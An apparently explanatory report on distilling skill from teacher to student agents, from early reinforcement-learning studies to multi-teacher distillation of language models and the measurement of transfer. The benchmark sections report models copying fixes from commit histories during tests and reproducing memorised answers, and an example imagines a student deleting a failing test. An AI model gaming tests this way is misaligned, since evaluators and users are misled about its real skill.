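A student can discover that a teacher is useful without any imitation loss or advice. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Heess and colleagues (2019) put a student and a teacher in the same simulated rooms. The student earned a reward for reaching a goal hidden in one of eight corners. The teacher knew where the goal was and went straight to it. The teacher was simply part of the student's environment, and the student earned no reward just for following it.

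The student learned to find the teacher, stay close and follow it to the goal. When the student could see the whole layout and the goal, the teacher made no difference to its learning. A student that had learned to follow could also find goals in a larger, nine-room building without further training, as long as the teacher was there.

Because the student had its own reward, it could learn from the teacher's behaviour even when their rewards differed. In another experiment, two fruits looked identical to the student, and the one that rewarded the teacher penalised the student. A student with memory learned to watch which fruit the teacher approached and take the other. Ordinary imitation would have taught it to take the fruit that penalised it.

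However, the student could become completely dependent on the teacher. When Borsa and colleagues removed the teacher, the student waited in its starting room for the teacher to appear. It had crossed the other rooms many times but had never needed to learn the way. They solved this by hiding the teacher during training with a probability that rose from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.75 and finally 1, and the student learned to manage alone.

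### When guidance replaces exploration

A student's dependence on its teacher is harder to notice while the teacher still chooses some of the student's actions. Banerjee and Racharla (2020), in *Human–agent transfer from observations*, compared HAT students with ordinary reinforcement learners on four small control tasks. The HAT students scored higher during training. They then tested saved copies of each student's own policy without the teacher's rules, over 1,000 episodes each. The HAT students' policies had improved more slowly than the ordinary learners', and the difference was particularly large on a pendulum-balancing task.

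Banerjee and Racharla attribute this to a lack of exploration. The teacher keeps leading the student through the same few good states, so the student learns little about the rest. A trainer should therefore test the student without help at regular intervals, as Torrey and Taylor did. If the student scores well with help but poorly without it, it still depends on the teacher.

### Finding out why a student has stalled

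If a student's unaided score levels off near its teacher's, the trainer can copy the student and continue training the copy with λ set to zero. What happens next suggests the cause:

- If the copy's score rises, the weight on the teacher was holding the student back, and λ should fall sooner.
- If the score stays flat, the student may never be trying the better actions. A larger entropy bonus or rewards for partial progress may help. The trainer should also check whether the task leaves any room for improvement.
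- If the score falls, the student is losing the skill it copied. The trainer can return to the saved version and lower λ more slowly, or keep a small weight permanently. In the two-action example, a permanent λ of 0.01 costs less than 0.01 in return.

A fall can also be temporary, so it makes sense to let the copy train for a while before giving up on it. The trainer should still keep the earlier version, because Tholl and colleagues' best student over 2,000 episodes was the one that stopped learning after 240.

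## Spreading skill among many agents

A developer may want a single model that can do mathematics, repair software and search the web. Training one model on all the rewards together often works poorly, because improving one skill can undo progress in another. The developer can instead train a separate specialist for each skill, then train one student to copy them all.

### Game-playing specialists

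In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu and colleagues (2015) trained a student to imitate teachers that played Atari games. Each teacher was a neural network that estimated the return from every possible action in one game. The student used most of its network for all ten games but had a separate output layer for each, and a label determined which layer it used.

The teachers' estimates are hard to copy directly because their scale differs between games and the best action is often only slightly better than the rest. Rusu and colleagues therefore converted them into probabilities at a temperature of 0.01. If a teacher rates moving left at 10.00 and moving right at 10.02, the student learns to move right with probability 0.88. It does not learn how many points to expect. The student outperformed a single network trained from reward on several games at once.

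### Merging language-model specialists

Several laboratories now build language models in a similar way and call it multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the procedure behind Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2-Flash:

1. Fine-tune a general model on examples from every domain.
2. Make one copy for each domain and train it there by reinforcement learning. These copies are the teachers.
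3. Return to the general model, which is the student, and let it attempt tasks from all the domains.
4. Send each attempt to the teacher for that task's domain, and move the student's token probabilities towards that teacher's.

According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), which also lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models built with MOPD, most developers route whole tasks by domain label in this way. The objective is the reverse KL divergence of ordinary on-policy distillation, added up over the domains:

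loss = Σ_d w_d · KL(student ‖ teacher_d)

Each term covers only the student's attempts at tasks from domain d, and w_d is that domain's weight. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives this objective for more than ten expert teachers, with weights that usually reflect each expert's importance. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging five experts, including one for software engineering and one for terminal use, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve.

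The laboratories disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. DeepSeek compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, arguing that scoring only the token the student wrote makes training noisy and often unstable. NVIDIA, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), scores only the written token because broader matching brought no gain in early trials and did worse on some agent benchmarks. The laboratories also differ on reward, which *Motif 3* leaves out of the objective and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) includes by default.

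Two of the reports give scores for the student and its specialists:

| Model and benchmark | Student before | Specialist | Student after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |
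| Nemotron 3 Ultra, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 173% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 88% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, BrowseComp | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 67% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 17% |

Both students closed most of the gap with the software specialist. The poor results all came from teachers that had learned from material the student never saw. MiMo's web-research teacher was the only one in its table trained by supervised fine-tuning. (Ma and colleagues' later table for the same model covers only teachers trained by reinforcement learning, so it omits this result.) *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller model, which learned well from a finance teacher trained by reinforcement learning but struggled with fine-tuned teachers for medicine and tool use.

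On-policy distillation can only correct attempts the student makes. It works when the teacher would choose better among steps the student already takes, but works badly when the student rarely starts on the right line of reasoning. NVIDIA explains the low figure for Humanity's Last Exam along these lines, noting that its reasoning teacher had trained on solutions written by another company's model.

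A short warm-up, in which the student imitates some of the teachers' training data, helped with part of this problem. It raised the final BrowseComp score from 33.0 to 44.4 and the office-task score from 35.3 to 46.7, but the exam score rose only from 26.3 to 26.7.

### Is it better than the alternatives?

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with five other ways of combining skills, all starting from the same 30-billion-parameter model. The first column of figures is the share of the specialists' lead that the student acquired, averaged over mathematics, instruction following and software repair.

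| Method | Share of the specialists' lead | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 94% | 50.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 88% | 48.8% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 86% | 48.8% |
| Imitating the specialists' recordings | 82% | 45.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 78% | 47.8% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% | 39.6% |

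MOPD ranked first, but on SWE-bench Verified it solved eight more of the 500 issues than the next two methods, with one attempt at each issue. Like kickstarting, it reduces training only for a developer who already has the teachers. The student learned software repair from about 30,000 attempts, while joint reinforcement learning needed at least 150,000 per domain. However, training the software teacher had already taken about 150,000 attempts. MOPD also lets separate teams train the specialists in parallel and restart one without disturbing the others.

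*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found smaller differences between methods. When the teachers were specialised versions of the student, four kinds of distillation, some of which used the student's own attempts, recovered similar shares of the teachers' skill. When the teachers were larger models, imitating their recordings taught the target skills better than MOPD did, but the student lost more of its other abilities.

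The teachers' origin can matter more than their strength. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger and better model from outside. The student then scored 51.6 per cent on AIME 2026, compared with 65.3 per cent under the original specialist and 54.5 per cent before any distillation. With a variant that compared the teacher's 64 most probable tokens, it scored 0.4 per cent. At the start of training, the outside teacher's divergence from the student was about five times the specialist's. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* describes one remedy for teachers of different origins, which adds to the student's original token scores only the change that specialist training made to the teacher's. This requires access to the teacher from before its specialist training.

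Specialists from the same origin can also drift too far. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, merged six specialists, each trained with extensive fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. Plain MOPD recovered 30.0 per cent of their average lead, less than the 42.3 per cent from the best method of merging weights. It also lowered the student's score on business tasks with tools from 72.9 to 69.3. A revised procedure recovered 97.0 per cent. It starts the student from the average of its own and all the specialists' weights, trains mainly on tasks that a specialist solves and the student doesn't, and adds a frozen copy of the starting student as another teacher to preserve what the student already knows. The specialists led by only 3.6 points on average, so plain MOPD finished 2.5 points below them and the revised version 0.1 below.

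Liang and colleagues also gave every specialist the same total weight. Their student's reasoning responses averaged 5,500 tokens and its perception responses 1,100, so a loss averaged over tokens would have given reasoning five times the influence for the same number of tasks. *Open-MOPD* (2026) describes this imbalance occurring even when every task goes to the right teacher. With equal weights, one specialist may still influence the student more than another. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), feedback on instruction following varied several times as much as feedback on mathematics and dominated the updates, and most of the improvement came from scaling it down.

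Skills also develop at different speeds. NVIDIA found that scores on some benchmarks peaked after a few steps and then declined. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it therefore taught the fast-learning domains mainly in a first stage. In the second stage, a frozen copy of the student replaced the agent and reasoning teachers, while other specialists kept teaching chat and vision. Teaching in sequence is risky without a safeguard like this. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites an experiment in which a student taught by three teachers in turn forgot severely unless the teachers planned in similar ways.

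### When the teachers disagree

Teachers that specialise in different domains rarely conflict, because they seldom have to answer the same question. Teachers can conflict when they do the same task differently. For example, if one steers a metre to the left of a post and the other a metre to the right, a student that minimises its average squared distance from both paths will steer straight into the post.

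A student that predicts probabilities can represent both options by giving left and right a probability of 0.5 each. Once it has moved left, it is in a state that only the left-hand teacher visited, so it no longer has conflicting examples to follow. But if the state doesn't show which side it chose, the student chooses again at every step, and has only a 1 in 16 chance of keeping to one side for five steps.

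Correcting the student towards both teachers at once can bring the collision back. With equal weights, the policy with the lowest total reverse KL gives each action a probability proportional to the square root of the product of the teachers' probabilities:

| | Left | Straight ahead | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 0.949 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| Second teacher | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.949 |
| Student cloned from equal recordings of both | 0.475 | 0.050 | 0.475 |
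| Student with the lowest total reverse KL | 0.276 | 0.448 | 0.276 |

Each teacher hits the post 5 per cent of the time, but the student hits it 45 per cent of the time. Reverse KL heavily penalises any action to which either teacher gives a very low probability, so the student shifts towards hitting the post, to which both give a low but not negligible probability. This is a good reason to send each task to a single teacher.

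Teachers can also disagree because they want different things. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, consider one driver who values speed and another who values safety. Each is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would do better on one aim without doing worse on the other. A student that clones both drivers is fast in some states and cautious in others. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that some other policy can outperform such a student on every aim by as much as a third of the highest possible return, even if the student learns from unlimited recordings.

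Training a separate student for each driver avoids this but wastes data, because the two drivers do the same thing in most situations. The paper's method looks for states in which the recordings show different actions. Each student then trains on all of its own teacher's recordings, plus the other teachers' recordings from states where no difference was found. If there are 1,000 states and the teachers differ in 50, the number of recordings needed from each teacher grows with the 50 differing states, and the combined number needed from all teachers grows with the full 1,000.

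The method counts a state as shared even if only one teacher visited it, so the cautious student may learn to drive fast there. This does little harm if a cautious driver rarely reaches that state. The main theory also assumes a limited set of states that recur exactly. A coding agent's state almost never recurs exactly, so a trainer would first have to decide which states are similar enough to compare.

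| Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Tell the student which teacher it is copying, so that it learns a policy for each | Recordings labelled by teacher, and someone to choose a label when the student is in use |
| Let one teacher supervise each task or state | Domains that don't overlap, or a way to score the teachers |
| Share only the states in which the teachers agree | Labelled recordings, comparable states and teachers that are each good by their own standards |

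*CHORUS* (2026) scores the teachers instead of relying on domain labels. Its agents write inputs for testing chip designs, and a simulator measures their quality. For each task, the student makes four attempts and each of two teachers makes two. The better teacher supervises the student if its best attempt beats the student's best. Otherwise, the student skips the task. The student therefore copies less as it improves. If the teachers disagree because one of them is wrong, and there is no test like the simulator to score them, the trainer can estimate each teacher's expertise instead.

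### Peers that are still learning

Agents can also learn from one another before any of them is an expert. A peer may perform better than the learner in some states and worse in others, so each agent has to decide whom to copy and when.

In *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), da Silva, Glatt and Costa had agents ask for advice in states they had seldom visited and give it in states they had visited often. An agent might, for instance, ask with probability 1.5 to the power of −√n after n visits, so it would always ask the first time, 44 per cent of the time after four visits and 13 per cent after 25. The method sped up learning in simulated football, although none of the advisers had finished training. But an agent can visit a state a thousand times and still act badly there, and it would still be likely to give advice.

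*Dual Policy Distillation*, by Lai, Zha and colleagues (2020), describes two agents that practise the same task, each copying the other mainly in states where it estimates that the other's expected return is higher. For example, one agent might be right in 90 per cent of the states in one half of a task and 50 per cent in the other half, while its peer is the reverse, so both average 70 per cent. Copying each other everywhere would only swap their strengths, but copying only where the other is better could bring both to 90 per cent. If they misjudged who was better one time in five, they would reach 82 per cent, and if they could only guess, they would stay at 70 per cent.

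In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2019), each agent learns policies for requesting and giving advice, in addition to its policy for the task. It trains the advice policies on how much the advice improves learning. The agents learned faster than with earlier hand-written rules for advice and coordinated in tasks where those rules failed. The method suits teams with a common reward, since a rival would have no reason to give good advice.

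All these agents had a channel for advice. Without one, an agent has to discover for itself that a neighbour is worth watching. The students of Borsa and colleagues did so when following the teacher led straight to a hidden goal. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that ordinary reinforcement learners usually fail to learn from experts, even when the experts are in view. They added a second training task, predicting the agent's next observation, which encouraged the agent to represent what the experts were doing. Agents trained this way learned skills that agents training alone did not discover, and could adapt to a new environment by using the experts in it. Those that also practised alone could keep the skills when the experts were gone.

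### Following an expert and remembering the route

DeepMind studied this last step in more detail in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). An agent moves through a simulated landscape with obstacles and coloured goals, and earns reward for visiting the goals in the right order. The order changes from one task to the next and the agent isn't told it, but an expert that knows it is present for part of the time. To measure what the agent takes from the expert, the researchers compared three scores with the expert's score E:

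transmission = ½ · (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo) / E

A_full is the agent's score with the expert present throughout, A_half its score when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo its score alone. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0. One that follows perfectly but can't continue after the expert leaves gets ½ + ¼, or 0.75. One that follows perfectly and then continues the route from memory gets 1.

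The agents learned to follow an expert and remember its demonstration through reinforcement learning alone. They needed a memory, experts to watch during training, periods when the expert was absent, and an extra training task of predicting where the other agent was. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, report that the skill carried over to a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. The agents could learn from a single demonstration by a person, even though their training used no human data.

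The agent keeps what it learns about a route in its short-term memory, and its weights don't change. Gemp and colleagues hope that later generations of agents will build on what earlier ones pass on, but these experiments tested only one step of that process, from an expert to an observer.

### Copies of copies

Tolerable losses of skill compound into large ones when each agent learns from the one before it. If each student retains 95 per cent of its teacher's skill, the tenth copy retains 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of the original skill, and the fourteenth retains less than half. Ten students that all copy the original would each retain 95 per cent, so it is worth keeping the original. This calculation assumes that every copy loses the same share. In practice, one copy may lose a rare skill completely, and no later copy can then recover it.

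Selection can slow the decline if copies vary. Suppose each copy retains 95 per cent of the skill on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each generation makes ten copies and passes on only the best. The best of ten retains about 99.6 per cent on average, so about 96 per cent of the skill survives ten generations. This requires a test that reliably identifies the best copy. If the test can't distinguish between the copies, only 60 per cent of the skill survives, the same as without selection.

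If every copy is worse than its teacher, selecting among the copies cannot produce progress. Some agents have to learn something new. If skill starts at 100 and each generation loses 5 per cent, the first loss is 5 points, and each generation has to learn 5 new points to keep skill at 100. If each generation learns only 3, skill falls to 84 after ten generations and eventually settles at 60, where the loss is also 3 points.

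Ma and colleagues ran one such cycle. Starting from their merged student, they trained new mathematics and instruction-following teachers by reinforcement learning, then merged them again. On a scale where the original specialists score 100, the first student scored 93.7, the new teachers 103.0 and the second student 98.6, so the new training added 9.3 points and copying lost 4.4. Software repair had no new training in the second round, and its score barely changed, from 50.4 to 50.2 per cent.

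### Why some agents have to learn from the world

A population of copiers also depends on someone noticing when the environment changes. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this with a simple model in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988). Learners lose some fitness by finding the right behaviour for themselves, while copiers avoid that loss by imitating a random member of the previous generation. The environment occasionally changes, and old behaviour stops working.

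In a simplified version, the right behaviour is worth 1, learning costs 0.3, and each generation has a 10 per cent chance of a change that makes all earlier behaviour useless. A learner always earns 0.7. A copier succeeds only if the agent it imitates was right and nothing has changed since. If copiers make up a share p of the population, their average payoff is

0.9 · (1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p)

| Share of copiers | Copier's payoff | Learner's payoff | Population average |
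|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| All | 0 | – | 0 |

Copiers avoid the effort of learning, so while they are rare they earn more than learners, and more agents start copying. As copiers become more common, they more often imitate other copiers whose behaviour is out of date. The shares of copiers and learners settle where both earn 0.70, the same as the population would have earned if nobody had ever copied.

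This result depends on agents switching to whatever works best for them. A developer who controls the whole population can keep the share of copiers near half, where the average is highest. The model also assumes that copiers choose at random. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) describes a computer tournament with 104 entries. The winning strategy learned almost entirely by copying and gave less weight to old information. It did well because agents mostly performed the best behaviour they knew, so copiers saw fewer failures, but some agents still had to discover those behaviours first.

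The copiers in Rogers' model also never check what they have copied. Suppose every agent instead copies first, tests the result and learns for itself only if the copy fails. In the example, copying then works nine times in ten and the average payoff rises to 0.97, provided that the test is always right and running it doesn't reduce the payoff. A coding agent with a good test suite comes close to these conditions.

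## Measuring whether the skill was transferred

Agents that check what they copy, and the people who train them, need a reliable test of whether the skill was transferred. A student can improve after training on a teacher's recordings without learning much from the teacher. It may have just got used to the harness, or the test may contain problems it had already seen. Results from different studies are also hard to compare because researchers use many different environments and metrics, which Gavenski and colleagues describe as a lack of standardisation.

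### Comparing three agents

The basic evaluation tests the untrained student, the trained student and the teacher on the same tasks, none of which appeared in training. All three start from the same states, with the same harness and limits on steps and tokens. Luo and colleagues recommend recording which tools, resources and supervision each agent can use. The teacher's help, including any demonstrations or hints in the student's prompt, has to stop before the test.

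Differences in the test set-up can look like learning. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it overhauled its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, and that models then scored significantly higher. A trainer who compared a teacher's January score with a student's March score would overestimate how close the student was to its teacher. Testers also leave out tasks that won't run on their machines, and these differ between testers. Epoch AI uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5.

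If the trainer has to rely on a published score for the teacher, it helps to reproduce a known result first. The Center for AI Safety did this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, checking its set-up against OpenAI's reported figures for GPT-5.4.

### The share of the gap closed

The three scores give a simple measure of transfer:

share of the gap closed = (trained − untrained) / (teacher − untrained)

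On SWE-bench Verified, for example, MiMo-V2-Flash gained 5.6 of the 6.4 points that separated it from its software specialist, or 88 per cent.

That figure is sensitive to small changes in the trained student's score. Shen and colleagues found that scores typically varied by 1.2 points between repetitions, and a change of that size would turn the share into 69 or 106 per cent. If the teacher's lead were 40 points, the same change would move the share by only 3 percentage points. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the raw scores, and using the share only if the teacher's lead is large enough to keep it stable.

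The share is meaningless if the teacher scores lower than the untrained student. Suppose the student scores 60 before training and 50 afterwards, and the teacher scores 55. The formula gives −10 / −5, or 200 per cent, although the student got worse.

The share of the gap closed may also not show where the improvement came from. Suppose the untrained student solves 20 of 100 tasks, the teacher solves those and 40 others, and the trained student solves 40, which closes half of the gap. If the teacher can solve all 20 of the newly solved tasks, copying is a plausible explanation. If the teacher fails on 15 of the 20, the student probably gained something more general, such as practice with the tools. Nemotron 3 Ultra closed 173 per cent of the gap to its specialist teacher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but it was also learning from several other teachers, so some of the gain may have come from them.

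### Agreement with the teacher is not success

Trainers often measure how frequently the student chooses the teacher's action in recorded states. This is easy to do because the student doesn't have to perform the task, but the result can overstate or understate how well the student would succeed at it.

Suppose a repair takes 40 steps and the student agrees with the teacher on 39 of them, but on the remaining step it deletes the failing test instead of correcting the code. The repair is worthless despite 97.5 per cent agreement. Another student might agree with the teacher on only four steps and still repair the bug, because it reads the files in a different order, finds the fault with a debugger the teacher never used, and writes a different patch that passes every test. In a measured case, the two wind-farm students of Bruninx and colleagues deviated from their teacher by the same amount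 on average, yet one ran the farm at a lower cost.

Agreement is still useful for testing what the student learned, as long as the tester chooses revealing states. Luo and colleagues give the example of a rule that blocks an action until a check has passed. If every test case passes the check, a student that has learned the rule behaves exactly like one that ignores it, and the difference shows only when the check fails. Similarly, a benchmark that scores the final patch can't measure whether a student has learned to roll back a bad edit unless some tasks give it one to roll back.

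The student's stated reasons need a separate test, because a student may repeat the teacher's explanation while basing its choice on something else. Luo and colleagues suggest changing the evidence cited in the explanation and checking whether the decision changes.

### Measuring learning over time

If the student continues to learn from reward, a single score leaves out how quickly it improved. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe these common measures:

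- The initial advantage, or jumpstart, is the student's lead over an unaided learner before either has practised.
- The time to threshold is the amount of practice needed to reach a chosen score.
- The area under the learning curve is the total reward collected during training.
- The final performance is the score at which learning levels off.

Two methods can easily rank differently on these. In this invented example, method A imitates the teacher at length before practising, and method B imitates briefly and then relies on reward:

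| Practice attempts | Score without a teacher | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| 2,000 | 15 | 55 | 60 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 58 | 75 |
| 4,000 | 50 | 60 | 80 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives these results, with the area in units of 1,000 attempts:

| Measure | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial advantage | 40 | 10 | A |
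| Attempts to reach a score of 50 | 1,000 | 1,667 | A |
| Attempts to reach a score of 60 | 4,000 | 2,000 | B |
| Area over 4,000 attempts | 213 | 210 | A |
| Area over 5,000 attempts, if both scores stay level | 273 | 290 | B |
| Final performance | 60 | 80 | B |

A researcher who favoured method A could report only the first two rows and still be accurate. Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 or extending the training by 1,000 attempts reverses the ranking.

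One agent can learn faster than another but collect less reward. In *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents learned one game after training on another. One reached the threshold score after 357 epochs (rounds of training) and collected a total reward of 74,932. Another reached it after 319 epochs but collected 65,376. An agent with no earlier training took 435 epochs and collected 47,960.

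The same paper divides the first agent's total by the unaided agent's and reports a transfer ratio of 1.56. Taylor and Stone's formula subtracts the unaided agent's total before dividing, which would give 0.56. The ratio also depends on how the task awards points. If the first agent collects 1,000 points and the unaided agent collects 500, Taylor and Stone's ratio is 1. If each agent also received one free point for each of 500 attempts, the totals would be 1,500 and 1,000 and the ratio would fall to 0.5, even though the agents had learned the same amount as before. Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures together.

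### Counting the teacher's cost

All these curves start when the student begins to practise, so they leave out the work of training the teacher. Taylor and Stone distinguish between ignoring that work because it is already done and adding it to the student's total. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls these settings weak and strong transfer. Weak transfer is useful for deciding how to use an existing teacher, and strong transfer for deciding whether to train one at all. Taylor and Stone found that most methods in their survey ignored the earlier training time.

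As with the mountain car, whether training a teacher reduces the total amount of training depends on how many students share it. The kickstarting teacher took 10 billion frames to train and saved a student 2.8 billion, so it would have taken four students to save more frames than the teacher used.

The cost of a language-model teacher includes every request, even those that produced recordings the trainer later discards. If a filter keeps 30 per cent of attempts, each recording in the training set takes more than three attempts on average. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these one-time costs separately from the tokens, tool calls and time that the student uses after deployment.

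A student that costs less to run than its teacher can still cost more overall if it resolves fewer issues. Suppose recordings and training cost $30,000, and the student handles an issue for $0.80 compared with the teacher's $3.80. If both resolved the same share of issues, the $3 saving per issue would cover the $30,000 after 10,000 issues. But if the student resolves 50 per cent and the teacher 70 per cent, the student leaves 2,000 more of those 10,000 issues for people to fix. At $50 each, these cost $100,000, so the student never pays for itself.

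### Repeated attempts at software repair

Two coding agents with the same resolve rate can behave very differently when they try each issue several times. Suppose one agent always resolves half of the issues and never the rest, while another has an even chance on every issue:

| | Always resolves the same half | Even chance on every issue |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve rate with one attempt | 50% | 50% |
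| Issues resolved at least once in four attempts | 50% | 94% |
| Issues resolved in all four attempts | 50% | 6% |

The middle row matters if a reliable test can pick out the good patch, and the last row matters if people have to depend on the agent every time. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench measures this consistency with pass^k, which requires all *k* attempts at a task to succeed.

Giving the student several attempts at each issue also helps to show what the training did. If the untrained student resolves 45 per cent of issues at least once in eight attempts, and the trained student resolves mostly the same issues on its first attempt, the training has made an existing skill more reliable and may have taught the student little that was new.

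Repeated attempts at the same issues provide less information about how an agent will perform on new issues than the same number of attempts at different issues. If an agent attempts each of 100 issues five times and always resolves the same 50, the standard error of its resolve rate is 5 percentage points. More repeats would not reduce it, but treating the 500 attempts as independent would wrongly give 2.2 points. Luo and colleagues therefore advise grouping the attempts at each task when calculating uncertainty.

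The choice of test issues also limits what a result can prove. A student that trained on old bugs from a project may know where its files are and how its developers usually fix things. This knowledge is useful, but it isn't a general debugging skill. Luo and colleagues' rule is to hold out the unit the claim is about. For example, a claim that a debugging strategy works across projects must be tested on whole repositories that contributed nothing to training.

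### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had lost much of its standing by late 2026, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its page. OpenAI created this subset of SWE-bench in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 tasks, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons for stopping.

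Some tests reject correct patches. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct repair with a different function name fails. In another, the issue describes one fault, but the tests check for three. The audit covered only tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent.

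The other reason is that models had seen the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for some tasks each model could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the issue. These problems reinforce each other, because a model that remembers the original fix also knows the names that an unfair test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter from a later version of the web framework Django, which the tests required but the issue did not explicitly specify.

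OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation five months later. The benchmark's best-known set has 731 public tasks, on which leading models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of these tasks are broken. Engineers identified 249 broken tasks, and an automated review identified 200. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable.

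If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored much above 70 per cent. Models must therefore have passed about a third of them. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete patch passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. Models could have passed other broken tasks because they had memorised the answers. Some models also found solutions during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. Epoch AI prevents this by deleting all history after the date of the issue and blocking network access.

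### What laboratories use instead

Laboratories have moved to newer benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 among the model's main results. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) cites Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 for the models that followed in November.

Some designs address known faults. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, an agent writes tests to suit each submitted solution, so a patch need not use the original developer's function names. The result therefore depends on the agent that writes the tests. SWE-sweep, which researchers from Meta, Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere released in October 2026, gives the agent one of 100 repositories with no issue description, so the agent has to find the bugs itself. A repair counts only if its hidden test passes and the project's existing tests still pass. The best model repaired 9.5 per cent of the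 4,100 known bugs, according to 杨 (2026) in *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews.

New benchmarks can develop the same problems as older ones as their tasks spread online. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every published score should come with an audit trail covering manual reviews, hidden requirements, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings about both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores. He would apply the same standard to laboratories' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't inspect.

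Most of the coding studies in earlier sections used SWE-bench Verified. Their results remain useful where they compare versions of one student on the same tasks. Suppose an untrained student, a trained student and a teacher score 20, 40 and 60 per cent on solvable tasks. If 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are impossible for all three, their overall scores fall to 14, 28 and 42 per cent, but training still closes half of the gap between the untrained student and the teacher.

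Leaked answers don't cancel out in this way. A teacher that has memorised fixes scores higher without having more skill to pass on, so the share of the gap that the student closes looks too small. If the teacher's recordings come from the same projects, they may also pass on memorised fixes, and the student's gain then looks like skill. Comparisons between students that began as different models are the least reliable, because one model may have been trained on more of the answers than the other.

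### Did the gain come from the teacher?

Even on a sound benchmark, a higher score proves only that the training helped. Luo and colleagues recommend a comparison with other training data of the same volume, using the same training budget. For example, a trainer could produce these results, which are invented, by training copies of one student on equal numbers of steps:

| Training data | Resolve rate |
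|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The teacher's actions, shuffled among states | 23% |
| The student's own successful attempts | 29% |
| A weaker teacher's successful attempts | 33% |
| The teacher's successful attempts | 35% |

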